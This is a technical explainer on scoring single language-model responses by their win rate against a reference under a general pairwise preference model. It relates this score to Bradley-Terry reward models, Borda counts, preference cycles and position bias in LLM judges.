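# Scoring single responses by their win rate against a reference under a general preference model

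## Pairwise preference models and the missing single score

In language model training, a preference model is a learned function that estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The most common design, the Bradley-Terry reward model, gives each response a score and derives the probability from the difference between two scores. A general preference model estimates the probability for each pair directly, without scores. It can therefore represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. However, it does not score single responses, so anyone who needs such a score has to construct one, for instance from the response's win rate against a fixed reference.

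### From comparisons to a reward

A user gives a language model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. The model produces the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, π(y | x). Researchers call this distribution a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

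Developers use preference data to adjust a policy. This data records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater, either a person or another language model, chose. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says a main reason for using comparisons is that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Some interfaces also let raters record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced the answers to a better-or-worse label before training. That label is purely relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct, and that both responses in a pair can be wrong.

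Raters cannot judge every response that a policy produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the judgments they have. The standard form uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write y ≻ y' for "the rater prefers y to y'", and let r(x, y) be the reward, a single number for response y to prompt x. Then

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

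The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 1/2. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. The response at log 2 beats the one at 0 with probability 2/3. The response at log 9 beats the one at 0 with probability 9/10 and the one at log 2 with probability 9/11. The three rewards determine every pairwise probability, and for a hundred responses, a hundred rewards would determine all 4,950.

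To build such a model, engineers replace the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the data, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't affect the fit, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

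A single score, or reward, for each response lets a developer rank many candidates. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N responses and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling uses the same ranking to make training data. Lambert reports that successful versions generate 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and the developers then fine-tune the policy on the top ones. A threshold on the reward can screen out poor responses as they arrive, and tracking the average reward of a deployed model's responses each week can reveal a decline. Both of these uses depend on the absolute level of the reward, which pairwise comparisons don't determine. In reinforcement learning, training aims to increase the reward, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy.

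### Modelling the pair directly

The Bradley-Terry formula is an assumption about how people choose, and a general preference model omits it. Munos and colleagues define such a model as a function P(y ≻ y' | x) that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a number between 0 and 1. One can read the number as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. The only requirement is antisymmetry:

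P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1.

If 70% of people prefer y to y', the other 30% prefer y' to y. A response compared with itself wins with probability 1/2. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) rescales the win probability P to 2P − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1 and changes sign when the two responses are swapped.

Every Bradley-Terry model is a general preference model, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), but the converse is false. For n responses, a general preference model has n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities, while a Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 independent differences between rewards. With three responses, the general model has three free quantities and the Bradley-Terry model has two, and the extra one is enough to allow a cycle.

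*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build a pairwise model, which is to join the prompt and the two responses into one text and train a language model to predict the winner. Munos and colleagues, for example, used a template containing a text and two summaries, to which the model answers 1 or 2. Because a language model processes text in order, its prediction can depend on which response comes first, which violates antisymmetry. Shuffling the order in the training data helps, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Running the model in both orders and averaging the two estimates of P(y ≻ y') restores antisymmetry exactly, but it doubles the number of evaluations, which is already large. Comparing all pairs among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations even in one order, while a reward model needs only 16.

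Developers still use pairwise preference models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes one trained on about 700,000 preference pairs to stand in for human raters, whom the developers could not afford. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, the judge is a large language model that reasons about two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The developers ran it on all pairs of responses sampled for a prompt. Because the judge reads both responses before scoring either, a response's score can change when it is paired with a different one.

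### Three consistent raters and a circular preference

A preference cycle is a set of three or more responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Munos and colleagues show that a cycle can arise even when each rater's preferences are consistent, using three raters who score three responses as follows.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | y3, y1, y2 |
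| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | y2, y3, y1 |
| Rater 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | y1, y2, y3 |

Each rater prefers whichever response has the higher score in their row, so each has a strict order and never contradicts it. Now pick one of the three at random and ask about a pair. Raters 1 and 3 prefer y1 to y2. Raters 2 and 3 prefer y2 to y3, and raters 1 and 2 prefer y3 to y1. Therefore

P(y1 ≻ y2) = P(y2 ≻ y3) = P(y3 ≻ y1) = 2/3.

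Each majority is a different pair of raters, so the group's preferences can form a cycle even though no individual rater's do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the 1780s. Averaging the raters' scores does not identify a best response either, because every response averages 5.

No scalar reward can reproduce these preferences. If the response with the higher reward is to win each comparison, then

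r(y1) > r(y2) > r(y3) > r(y1),

and r(y1) would have to be greater than itself. Swamy and colleagues make this argument, as does *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), and it holds for any formula in which the higher reward wins. For the Bradley-Terry formula, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, put a figure on the mismatch. Going round the cycle, the differences between rewards cancel:

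[r(y1) − r(y2)] + [r(y2) − r(y3)] + [r(y3) − r(y1)] = 0.

But a win probability of 2/3 requires a difference of log 2, so the same sum would have to equal 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 1/2 for every pair. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry reward models did about as well as random guessing on data with cyclic preferences, while their own model was almost perfectly accurate.

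Their design replaces the reward with a vector. In the smallest version, each response has two coordinates, a and b, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are a_i b_j − b_i a_j. Swapping i and j flips the sign, so antisymmetry holds by construction. If b equals 1 for every response, the expression reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But the vectors can also represent cycles. If three vectors of equal length are 120 degrees apart, each beats the next by the same margin. Like a reward model, this model needs only one evaluation per response, but it produces a vector, and the vectors have no inherent order from best to worst.

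### How often preferences cycle

Preferences can cycle, but it is less clear how often they do. Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals have circular preferences. Whether or not they do, Swamy and colleagues think the pooled judgments of many raters are likely to contain cycles. A theorem by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, supports this view. They first proved that a reward can match the majority's choice in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They then considered three or more raters who each rank n responses at random, filling the places from the top down, with the chance of choosing each remaining response proportional to a fixed weight. As n grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

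The theorem concerns whether a cycle exists somewhere among many responses, not what share of comparisons belong to one. It also assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a common set of weights, which real raters may not do. A reward model can be a decent approximation even when there are some cycles, and Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. But a reward model can also be wrong when there are no cycles. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer a to c. A reward can put the three in the right order, but the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the first two figures that 69% prefer a to c, because it requires a stronger form of transitivity than the absence of cycles.

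Cycles also occur when the raters are language models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that language models' repeated choices often form cycles. Earlier work had treated these cycles as noise around one underlying order. Chawla and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own consistent order, and concluded that such a mixture often underlies the aggregate choices. A single language model can thus resemble the panel of three raters above.

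Policies can form a cycle even when the responses themselves have a clear order. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the higher number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This can happen because a win counts the same whether the margin is one or eight.

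### "Which of these two?" and "how good is this one?"

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes pointwise reward models, which give each response its own score, from pairwise ones, which take two responses and return the better one. It adds that repeated comparisons can produce a ranking. If the preferences form a cycle, however, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. In a knockout between the three responses above, with the majority deciding each match, the response that sits out the first round always wins. If y1 meets y2 first, y1 wins and then loses to y3. If y2 meets y3 first, y2 wins and then loses to y1. If y3 meets y1 first, y3 wins and then loses to y2.

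Even a ranking would not be enough for every purpose. It can identify the best of sixteen candidates, but not show whether that candidate is good enough to give a user. A filter often receives a single response, with nothing to compare it to. Someone monitoring a deployed model wants to compare this month's responses with last month's, although the prompts have changed and no comparisons were made across months. The usual reinforcement-learning methods also need a number for each response the policy samples. A general preference model can give the probability that y1 beats y2, but it can't score y1 alone, because it is defined only for pairs and no second response has been specified.

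## Defining and computing the win-rate score

To score a single response with a general preference model, one must first choose what to compare it with. Call this the reference, μ. The win-rate score of a response y is the average probability that y beats a response y' drawn from μ:

s_μ(y) = P(y ≻ μ) = Σ μ(y') P(y ≻ y'),

where the sum runs over all responses y', and μ(y') is the probability of drawing y'. Both responses answer the same prompt x, which the formulas from here on leave out.

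The reference can be a policy, a finite set of responses or a single response. With a policy, such as the model before a round of training, the sum covers every text the model could write, so in practice one estimates it from samples. With a set of m responses, the score is the average of m probabilities. With a single response y0, it is P(y ≻ y0). Sets and single responses must answer the same prompt as y, so someone has to prepare them for each prompt, while a policy can answer any prompt.

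### From the Borda count to a reward

The idea comes from a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda devised in 1770. Each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. With V voters and n candidates, y's total is the number of times a voter prefers y to a rival, and dividing it by V(n − 1) gives the average share of voters who prefer y to a rival. For example, the three raters with circular preferences give y1 one, zero and two points. That is three points out of a possible six, or 1/2, which is also the average of y1's 2/3 chance of beating y2 and its 1/3 chance of beating y3.

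Borda's rule needs full rankings, but the average win probability can also be estimated from separate comparisons, as in dueling bandits, a branch of machine learning. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and receives a noisy reward each time. In the dueling version, the learner picks two arms and finds out only which one won. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) defines an arm's Borda score as the probability that it beats another arm chosen uniformly at random. It also describes a "Borda reduction", in which the learner tries out an arm by dueling it with a random opponent and counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average result is the arm's Borda score, so any ordinary bandit algorithm can search for the arm with the highest score. This works for every set of preferences,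 because some arm always has the highest Borda score, even when no arm beats all the others.

Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) call ranking by Borda score the "sum of expectations" ranking in their survey, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. They present it as a soft version of Copeland's rule, which counts how many opponents an option beats more than half the time. Unlike Copeland's rule, the Borda score gives more credit for a 99% win than for a 51% win.

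The Borda score weights every opponent equally. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, allow any set of weights that sum to 1, so their weighted Borda score has the same formula as s_μ. Putting all the weight on one opponent gives the single-response reference.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) brought the quantity to language models in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They set the reward to r(y) = p*(y ≻ μ), where p* is the true preference probability and μ is the policy that wrote the responses shown to raters, but they then derive a training method that avoids computing this reward. Munos and colleagues define the same average for any opposing policy. They also average over the responses of a policy π to get P(π ≻ μ), the win rate of one policy against another. In their training method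 the opponent changes, so the same response can score differently from one step to the next.

### What the values mean

A score of 1 means that everyone prefers y to anything the reference can produce, and a score of 0 means the opposite. A score of 1/2 is the average level of the reference itself, whatever the reference is. To prove this, draw y and y' independently from μ. The average score of μ's own responses is

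A = E[P(y ≻ y')].

The two draws are interchangeable, so A also equals E[P(y' ≻ y)]. The two probabilities add up to 1 for every pair by antisymmetry, so 2A = 1 and A = 1/2. The proof uses only antisymmetry, so it holds even if the preferences contain cycles. Azar and colleagues use this identity to show that they can use individual votes to fit a training objective written in terms of scores.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with P(a ≻ b) = 0.6, P(b ≻ c) = 0.9 and P(a ≻ c) = 0.55. The reference is uniform, so it produces each response a third of the time.

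| | against a | against b | against c | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The three scores must average 1/2, and they do, although no single response scores 1/2. Response a beats both of the others and b beats c, so there is no cycle. Even so, b has the highest score because its large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a. The score of 0.55 for a is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random draw from the reference, not the share of opponents it beats by majority, which is 100%.

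The table counts a response's comparison with itself as 1/2. Suk and Agarwal do the same, while Jamieson and colleagues leave it out, which would give 0.575, 0.65 and 0.275. With n responses, including the self-comparison multiplies every score's distance from 1/2 by (n − 1)/n. This preserves the order but limits how high a score can go. In an example from Azar and colleagues, one of two responses always beats the other, yet it scores 3/4 under a uniform reference because half of its opponents are copies of itself. A response that the reference produces with probability μ(y) can score at most 1 − μ(y)/2. The limit hardly matters for long texts, since a policy rarely produces the same one twice.

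### Estimating the score

When the reference is a policy, a developer can estimate the score in three steps:

1. Draw K responses to the prompt from μ.
2. For each draw, run the preference model twice, once with y first and once with y second, and combine the two outputs into one probability that y wins.
3. Average the K probabilities.

If the draws are independent, the standard error of the result is at most 0.5/√K, because a number between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. This bound is 0.1 for 25 draws and 0.05 for 100. The actual error is often smaller. In the example, b's three win probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so 25 draws give a standard error of about 0.04. Asking one random rater about each draw and recording only a win or a loss would give about 0.10, and matching the accuracy of the probabilities would take roughly five times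 as many draws.

To score several candidates, one can compare them all with the same K draws. This avoids generating new reference responses for each candidate and usually makes the differences between scores more accurate. If the draws are weak, every candidate scores too high, and the error partly cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For b and c in the example, sharing 25 draws reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.056 to 0.042. Jamieson and colleagues use shared opponents in their algorithm, which picks one random arm per round and compares it with every arm still in contention.

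Sharing can also increase the standard error, as it does for responses a and c, where the error rises from 0.037 to 0.042. Response a does best against b, while c does worst against b, so each draw of b pushes their scores in opposite directions. This cannot happen under a Bradley-Terry model, where a weak reference response is easier for every candidate to beat.

The number of draws needed to separate two scores grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. The gap between b and a is 0.05, and it takes 72 shared draws before the gap is twice its standard error. Jamieson and colleagues prove that the same dependence applies to any method of finding the arm with the highest Borda score, unless the method can exploit structure in the preferences.

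Scoring N candidates against K responses drawn from the reference, in both orders, takes 2NK runs of a pairwise model, or 800 runs for 16 candidates and 25 draws. If the candidates serve as each other's reference, each comparison counts toward two scores, and 240 runs cover every pair of the 16 in both orders.

More draws reduce the sampling error but not the preference model's own errors, which can be larger than a reward model's. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which a scalar reward describes the true preferences. In that case, the upper bound on the largest error is about √m times as large when every pair is estimated separately as when rewards are estimated, where m is the number of responses, because a reward estimate can pool all m − 1 comparisons that involve a response. This result compares bounds, not measured errors. Averaging over a reference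 also recovers some of the pooling, because independent errors in different pairs partly cancel. Errors shared by all pairs do not cancel. For example, if the model overrates long responses, a long y gains in almost every comparison, however many draws there are.

### Correcting for position bias

The second step of the procedure runs the model in both orders because the order often affects the result. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this by showing 1,120 pairs of answers to language model judges in both orders. If order had no effect, swapping the answers would always reverse the verdict. The verdict did not reverse for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76% with Llama3-8B-Instruct. All three are small models, so the figures may overstate the problem for stronger judges.

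How best to combine the two orders depends on the form of the bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 language model judges in both orders, treats the bias as a constant shift in the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Let ℓ be the log-odds that y wins when order has no effect, and β the judge's bias toward whichever response comes first. The judge then gives log-odds of ℓ + β when y comes first and ℓ − β when it comes second. Their average is ℓ, which can be converted back to a probability. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this model, judgments in both orders are necessary and sufficient to determine ℓ and β separately.

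Averaging the two probabilities gives a slightly different answer. If the unbiased probability is 0.9 and β is 1, the judge's two probabilities are 0.96 and 0.77, which average to 0.86. Averaging probabilities always pulls the result toward 1/2 but never past it, so the winner of each pair stays the same. Both methods restore antisymmetry, so the average score is again 1/2.

Neither correction is perfect. Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that the effect of order varies with the task and with how close the comparison is, so a constant shift is only an approximation. If the judge returns only a verdict, there are no log-odds to average, and the simplest option is to count a win in both orders as 1 and a split as 1/2.

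Developers can check for position bias by drawing pairs of responses from μ and running the model on each pair in one order only. Without position bias, the response shown first wins half the time on average, so a clear departure from 1/2 reveals the bias.

### Averaging log-odds instead of win rates

One can also average the log-odds of the preference probabilities over the reference, instead of the probabilities themselves. Zhang and colleagues, whose vector-based preference model can represent cycles, train policies on this quantity. Its average over μ's own responses is 0, whereas the average win rate is 1/2, because swapping two responses flips the sign of their log-odds. In the example with a, b and c, the mean log-odds are 0.20, 0.60 and −0.80, in the same order as the win rates. Azar and colleagues show that if a Bradley-Terry reward exists, the mean log-odds of y equal its reward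 minus the average reward under μ.

The two averages differ most when a comparison is nearly certain. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. A single lopsided comparison can therefore decide the ranking by mean log-odds. In an example from Azar and colleagues with four responses, y4 beats each of the others with probability 0.75, while y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99 but loses to y3 and y4 with probability 0.75. Under a uniform reference, y4 comes first by either measure, with a win rate of 0.69 against 0.50 for y1, and mean log-odds of 0.82 against 0.60. If the 0.99 is changed to 0.999, the win rate of y1 rises by only about 0.002, but its mean log-odds rise to 1.18, ahead of y4.

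Few preference models are accurate enough to tell 0.99 from 0.999, so this sensitivity is a serious weakness. It is worst when the probabilities are estimated from only a few votes. If y wins every comparison in a small sample, its estimated win probability is 1 and its log-odds are infinite, even if the true probability is only 0.8. The bound of 0.5/√K on the standard error also doesn't apply to log-odds, because they have no upper limit.

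The main attraction of the mean log-odds is that they are easy to compute with the design of Zhang and colleagues, the General Preference embedding Model. Its full version extends each response's vector, or embedding, from one pair of coordinates to k pairs (a_i, b_i). It also gives each prompt k non-negative weights λ_i, which set how much each pair of coordinates counts. The log-odds that y beats y' are

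ℓ(y, y') = Σ λ_i (a_i b'_i − b_i a'_i),

where the primes mark the coordinates of y'. With enough coordinates, this formula can reproduce any antisymmetric table of log-odds. The model also scales each vector to length 1, so the log-odds can never exceed the largest weight, which rules out infinite values.

In this formula the coordinates of y' appear only to the first power. To average over the reference, it is therefore enough to average the reference vectors. If ā_i and b̄_i are their average coordinates, then

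E[ℓ(y, y')] = Σ λ_i (a_i b̄_i − b_i ā_i).

After computing the average vector once for a prompt, one can score any new response with a single product. But averaging discards information. If k is 1 and the reference consists of three vectors 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of a cycle, their average is zero, so every response has mean log-odds of 0, including responses outside the reference.

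The shortcut doesn't work for the win rate, because the logistic function must convert each log-odds value to a probability before averaging. For example, converting b's mean log-odds gives 0.645, but its win rate is 0.60. The win rate still takes little compute with this model. Scoring 16 candidates against 25 draws takes 41 runs of the language model, one for each response, instead of 800. The mean log-odds then need 16 products of short vectors and the win rates need 400, but either takes negligible compute compared with a single run of the model.

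Zhang and colleagues found that the model was also more accurate than a Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark for telling better responses from worse ones. With the best vector size they tried, it scored 82.3% against the Bradley-Terry model's 74.9% when both were built on a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the gap was much smaller, at 91.9% against 90.6%.

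## Why an ordinary reward model already ranks by win rate

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores a response without an explicit reference, but the policy that generated its training data acts as one. Munos and colleagues prove that if the training pairs come from a policy π, the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's true win rate against π, even when no reward can reproduce every pairwise preference. The reward therefore ranks responses in the same order as s_π, the win-rate score with π as the reference.

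### Matching predicted wins to actual wins

For each training example, suppose a developer draws two responses independently from π and a random rater picks the better one. Write P(y ≻ y') for the true probability that y wins and P_r(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')) for the probability that a reward r predicts. With unlimited data, minimizing the usual loss means choosing r to maximize

L(r) = Σ π(y) π(y') P(y ≻ y') log P_r(y ≻ y'),

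where the sum runs over all ordered pairs.

To find the maximum, differentiate L with respect to the reward of one response, z. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so raising r(z) has two effects:

- If z beats y, the log-probability of that outcome rises at the rate 1 − P_r(z ≻ y).
- If z loses to y, the log-probability of that outcome falls at the rate P_r(z ≻ y).

Since z wins with probability P(z ≻ y), the average effect against y is

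P(z ≻ y)(1 − P_r(z ≻ y)) − (1 − P(z ≻ y)) P_r(z ≻ y) = P(z ≻ y) − P_r(z ≻ y).

Averaging over opponents, and multiplying by the chance of drawing z in the first place, gives

∂L/∂r(z) = π(z) [P(z ≻ π) − P_r(z ≻ π)].

This derivative is zero at the maximum, so the predicted win rate P_r(z ≻ π) equals the true win rate s_π(z) for every response z that π can produce.

Statisticians knew this condition long before language models. In sports rankings, the condition is that each team's expected number of wins, given the matches it played, equals its actual number. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) calls this the retrodictive criterion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the proof above doesn't need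 that assumption.

Halpern and colleagues also give a short argument for the ranking. Let f(t) be the win rate against π that the fitted model predicts for a response with reward t:

f(t) = Σ π(y') σ(t − r(y')).

Each term increases with t, so f does too. The matching condition gives s_π(y) = f(r(y)), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher win rate.

In the previous section, the responses a, b and c had win-rate scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.35 under a uniform reference. If we fix the reward of b at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.22 for a and −1.08 for c. These rewards rank b first, as the scores do, but they predict the individual pairs badly.

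| | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| b beats c | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| a beats c | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Every prediction is off by about 0.15, and the model predicts the wrong winner between a and b. But the errors cancel for each response. The model underrates a against b and overrates it against c by the same amount, so a's average is still 0.55.

Reward and win rate rank single responses in the same order, but their averages can rank policies differently. Munos and colleagues show this with a Bradley-Terry example in which the rewards are 0, log 2 and log 9. One policy produces the log 9 response a third of the time and the 0 response otherwise, for an average reward of 0.73. Another always produces the log 2 response, for an average of 0.69. Despite its lower average reward, the second policy beats the first in 50 out of 99 comparisons.

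### When the match breaks down

The proof sets the derivative to zero for each response separately, so it requires a reward function that can give every response its own value. A neural network computes all its rewards from shared parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Suppose the network in the example must give a and c the same reward. The best fit then matches only their average win rate, 0.45, and predicts that b beats each of them with probability 0.65. The true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.90.

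A more detailed representation of the responses reduces this kind of error but does not always improve the overall fit. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts, one from responses that the model cannot tell apart and one from preferences that no reward can reproduce. More detail reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes cycles that a cruder representation hid. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

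Restricting the reward can cause worse failures than blurring. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a network. Such a model can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights with the lowest total loss may misrank a unanimous pair because they fit other pairs better. An unrestricted reward cannot make this mistake if each rater has a consistent order. Any rater who prefers the worse response to a third one also prefers the better response to that third one, so the better response has the higher win rate.

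The result also depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. If both responses are drawn independently from π, every response faces the same mix of opponents. Otherwise, the fit matches each response's win record against the responses it was compared with, and those records may not be comparable. Suppose raters compare a with b and b with c equally often, but never a with c. A reward that ranks a first, b second and c last can then fit both pairs exactly. It predicts that a beats c with probability 0.93, but the true probability is 0.55. It also ranks a above b, although b wins 65% of its comparisons in this data and a wins 60%.

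Sports leagues have the same problem when some teams face harder opponents. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* calls it a familiar result that the Bradley-Terry model ranks teams by their win-loss records if the schedule is balanced. Preference data for language models may be far from balanced. If each pair compares a response from a new model with one from an old model, the new model's responses are never compared with each other.

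The ranking also depends on the type of label. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers label each pair by majority vote and discard the size of the majority. This replaces probabilities above 1/2 with 1 and those below 1/2 with 0. A response's win rate then becomes the share of opponents it beats by majority, so the fitted reward follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. In the example, this moves response a from second place to first.

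Labels of 0 and 1 create a further difficulty. If a response wins all its comparisons, L has no maximum, because raising that response's reward always improves the fit. A common remedy is to add a penalty on squared rewards, with a strength λ. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that for a uniform set of responses the condition then becomes

true win rate of y = predicted win rate of y + λ r(y).

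The two win rates no longer match exactly, but the right-hand side still increases with r(y), so ranking the responses by reward or by win rate gives the same order.

### Differences between raters that the data leave out

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a closely related result about what the reward does when raters disagree. If pairs are chosen uniformly from a finite set of responses, the win-rate score is the Borda score, and an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by it, with or without the penalty. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a policy that simply maximizes this reward always produces the response with the highest Borda score.

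Siththaranjan and colleagues use the result to analyze hidden context, their term for information that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity, since developers usually pool many people's judgments. Other examples are the rater's momentary errors and the instructions the rater was following. The reward model gives each response a single score, so it averages over these differences, and according to the theorem it does so by Borda count.

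They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, while the other 20% badly need the information. A response that mentions the grant then wins only 20% of its comparisons with one that omits it, so the reward model learns to score the response that mentions it lower.

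The strength of the minority's need has no effect because a Borda score is an average of percentiles. A response's percentile for a given rater is the share of responses that the rater values less, and the score averages these percentiles over raters. A response at the top of a rater's list gets the same percentile whether the rater finds it vital or only marginally better than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, so the problem is not specific to the Bradley-Terry model.

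The experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. One reward model was trained on each half and a third on both, and all three were tested on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response for 52% of the prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the model trained on both for 25%. The model trained on both had no information about which question a rater had been answering, so it mixed the two standards into one score.

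Computing the win rate explicitly does not solve the problem of hidden context. A general preference model also estimates the probability that a random rater prefers y to y', so P(y ≻ y') already averages over that context, whichever reference is chosen.

### The reward changes with the training responses

If the reward matches win rates against π, a different π should give a different reward. Munos and colleagues prove that it does unless the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the best-fitting model gets the preference probability wrong for even one pair, there is another distribution over the same responses for which the gaps between the fitted rewards are different.

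The proof makes one response in the badly fitted pair more common and halves the probability of all the others. In the example, this can raise c's share of the data from one-third to two-thirds. The true win rate of b against the new mix is 0.75, but the old rewards imply only 0.67, because they understate how easily b beats c. The new fit must match 0.75, so refitting widens b's reward lead over a from 0.22 to 0.97 and lowers the predicted chance that a beats b from 0.45 to 0.27. The true chance is still 0.60, since the raters' preferences have not changed.

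Procaccia and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. One dataset contained the original descriptions, and the other also contained near-copies of some of them. The reward model trained on the first dataset scored descriptions of romance highest on average, while the one trained on the second scored descriptions of art highest. The test covered a single prompt and was designed to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often near-copies distort real reward models.

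Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe more generally what the fit recovers. They prove that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimizing the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted preferences. For a pair with true probability p and predicted probability q, this divergence is

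p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. Fitting therefore projects the true preferences onto the set of Bradley-Terry models, picking the model that is closest on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

This description also covers unbalanced data, where the win-rate result fails. It implies that the choice of data doesn't matter if some reward reproduces the preferences exactly, because the divergence can then be zero on every pair at once, however the data weight them. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can create such data. If one generator writes all the winning responses and another independently writes all the losing ones, the resulting preferences always fit a Bradley-Terry model. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first generator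 to its probability under the second.

Two rankings may fit almost equally well under the projection. In the example with uniform data, the best fit has an average divergence of 0.058. The best Bradley-Terry model that gives a and b equal rewards has an average divergence of 0.061, and any model that ranks a above b has a higher one. In theory, b ranks first, but a network trained on limited data could easily miss such a small difference.

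### Why compute the win rate explicitly?

Since a reward model already ranks by win rate, the main benefit of an explicit score is control over the reference. A reward model's reference is the mix of responses in its training data, which its users may know little about. Anyone who computes s_μ from a general preference model has to choose μ and can report it.

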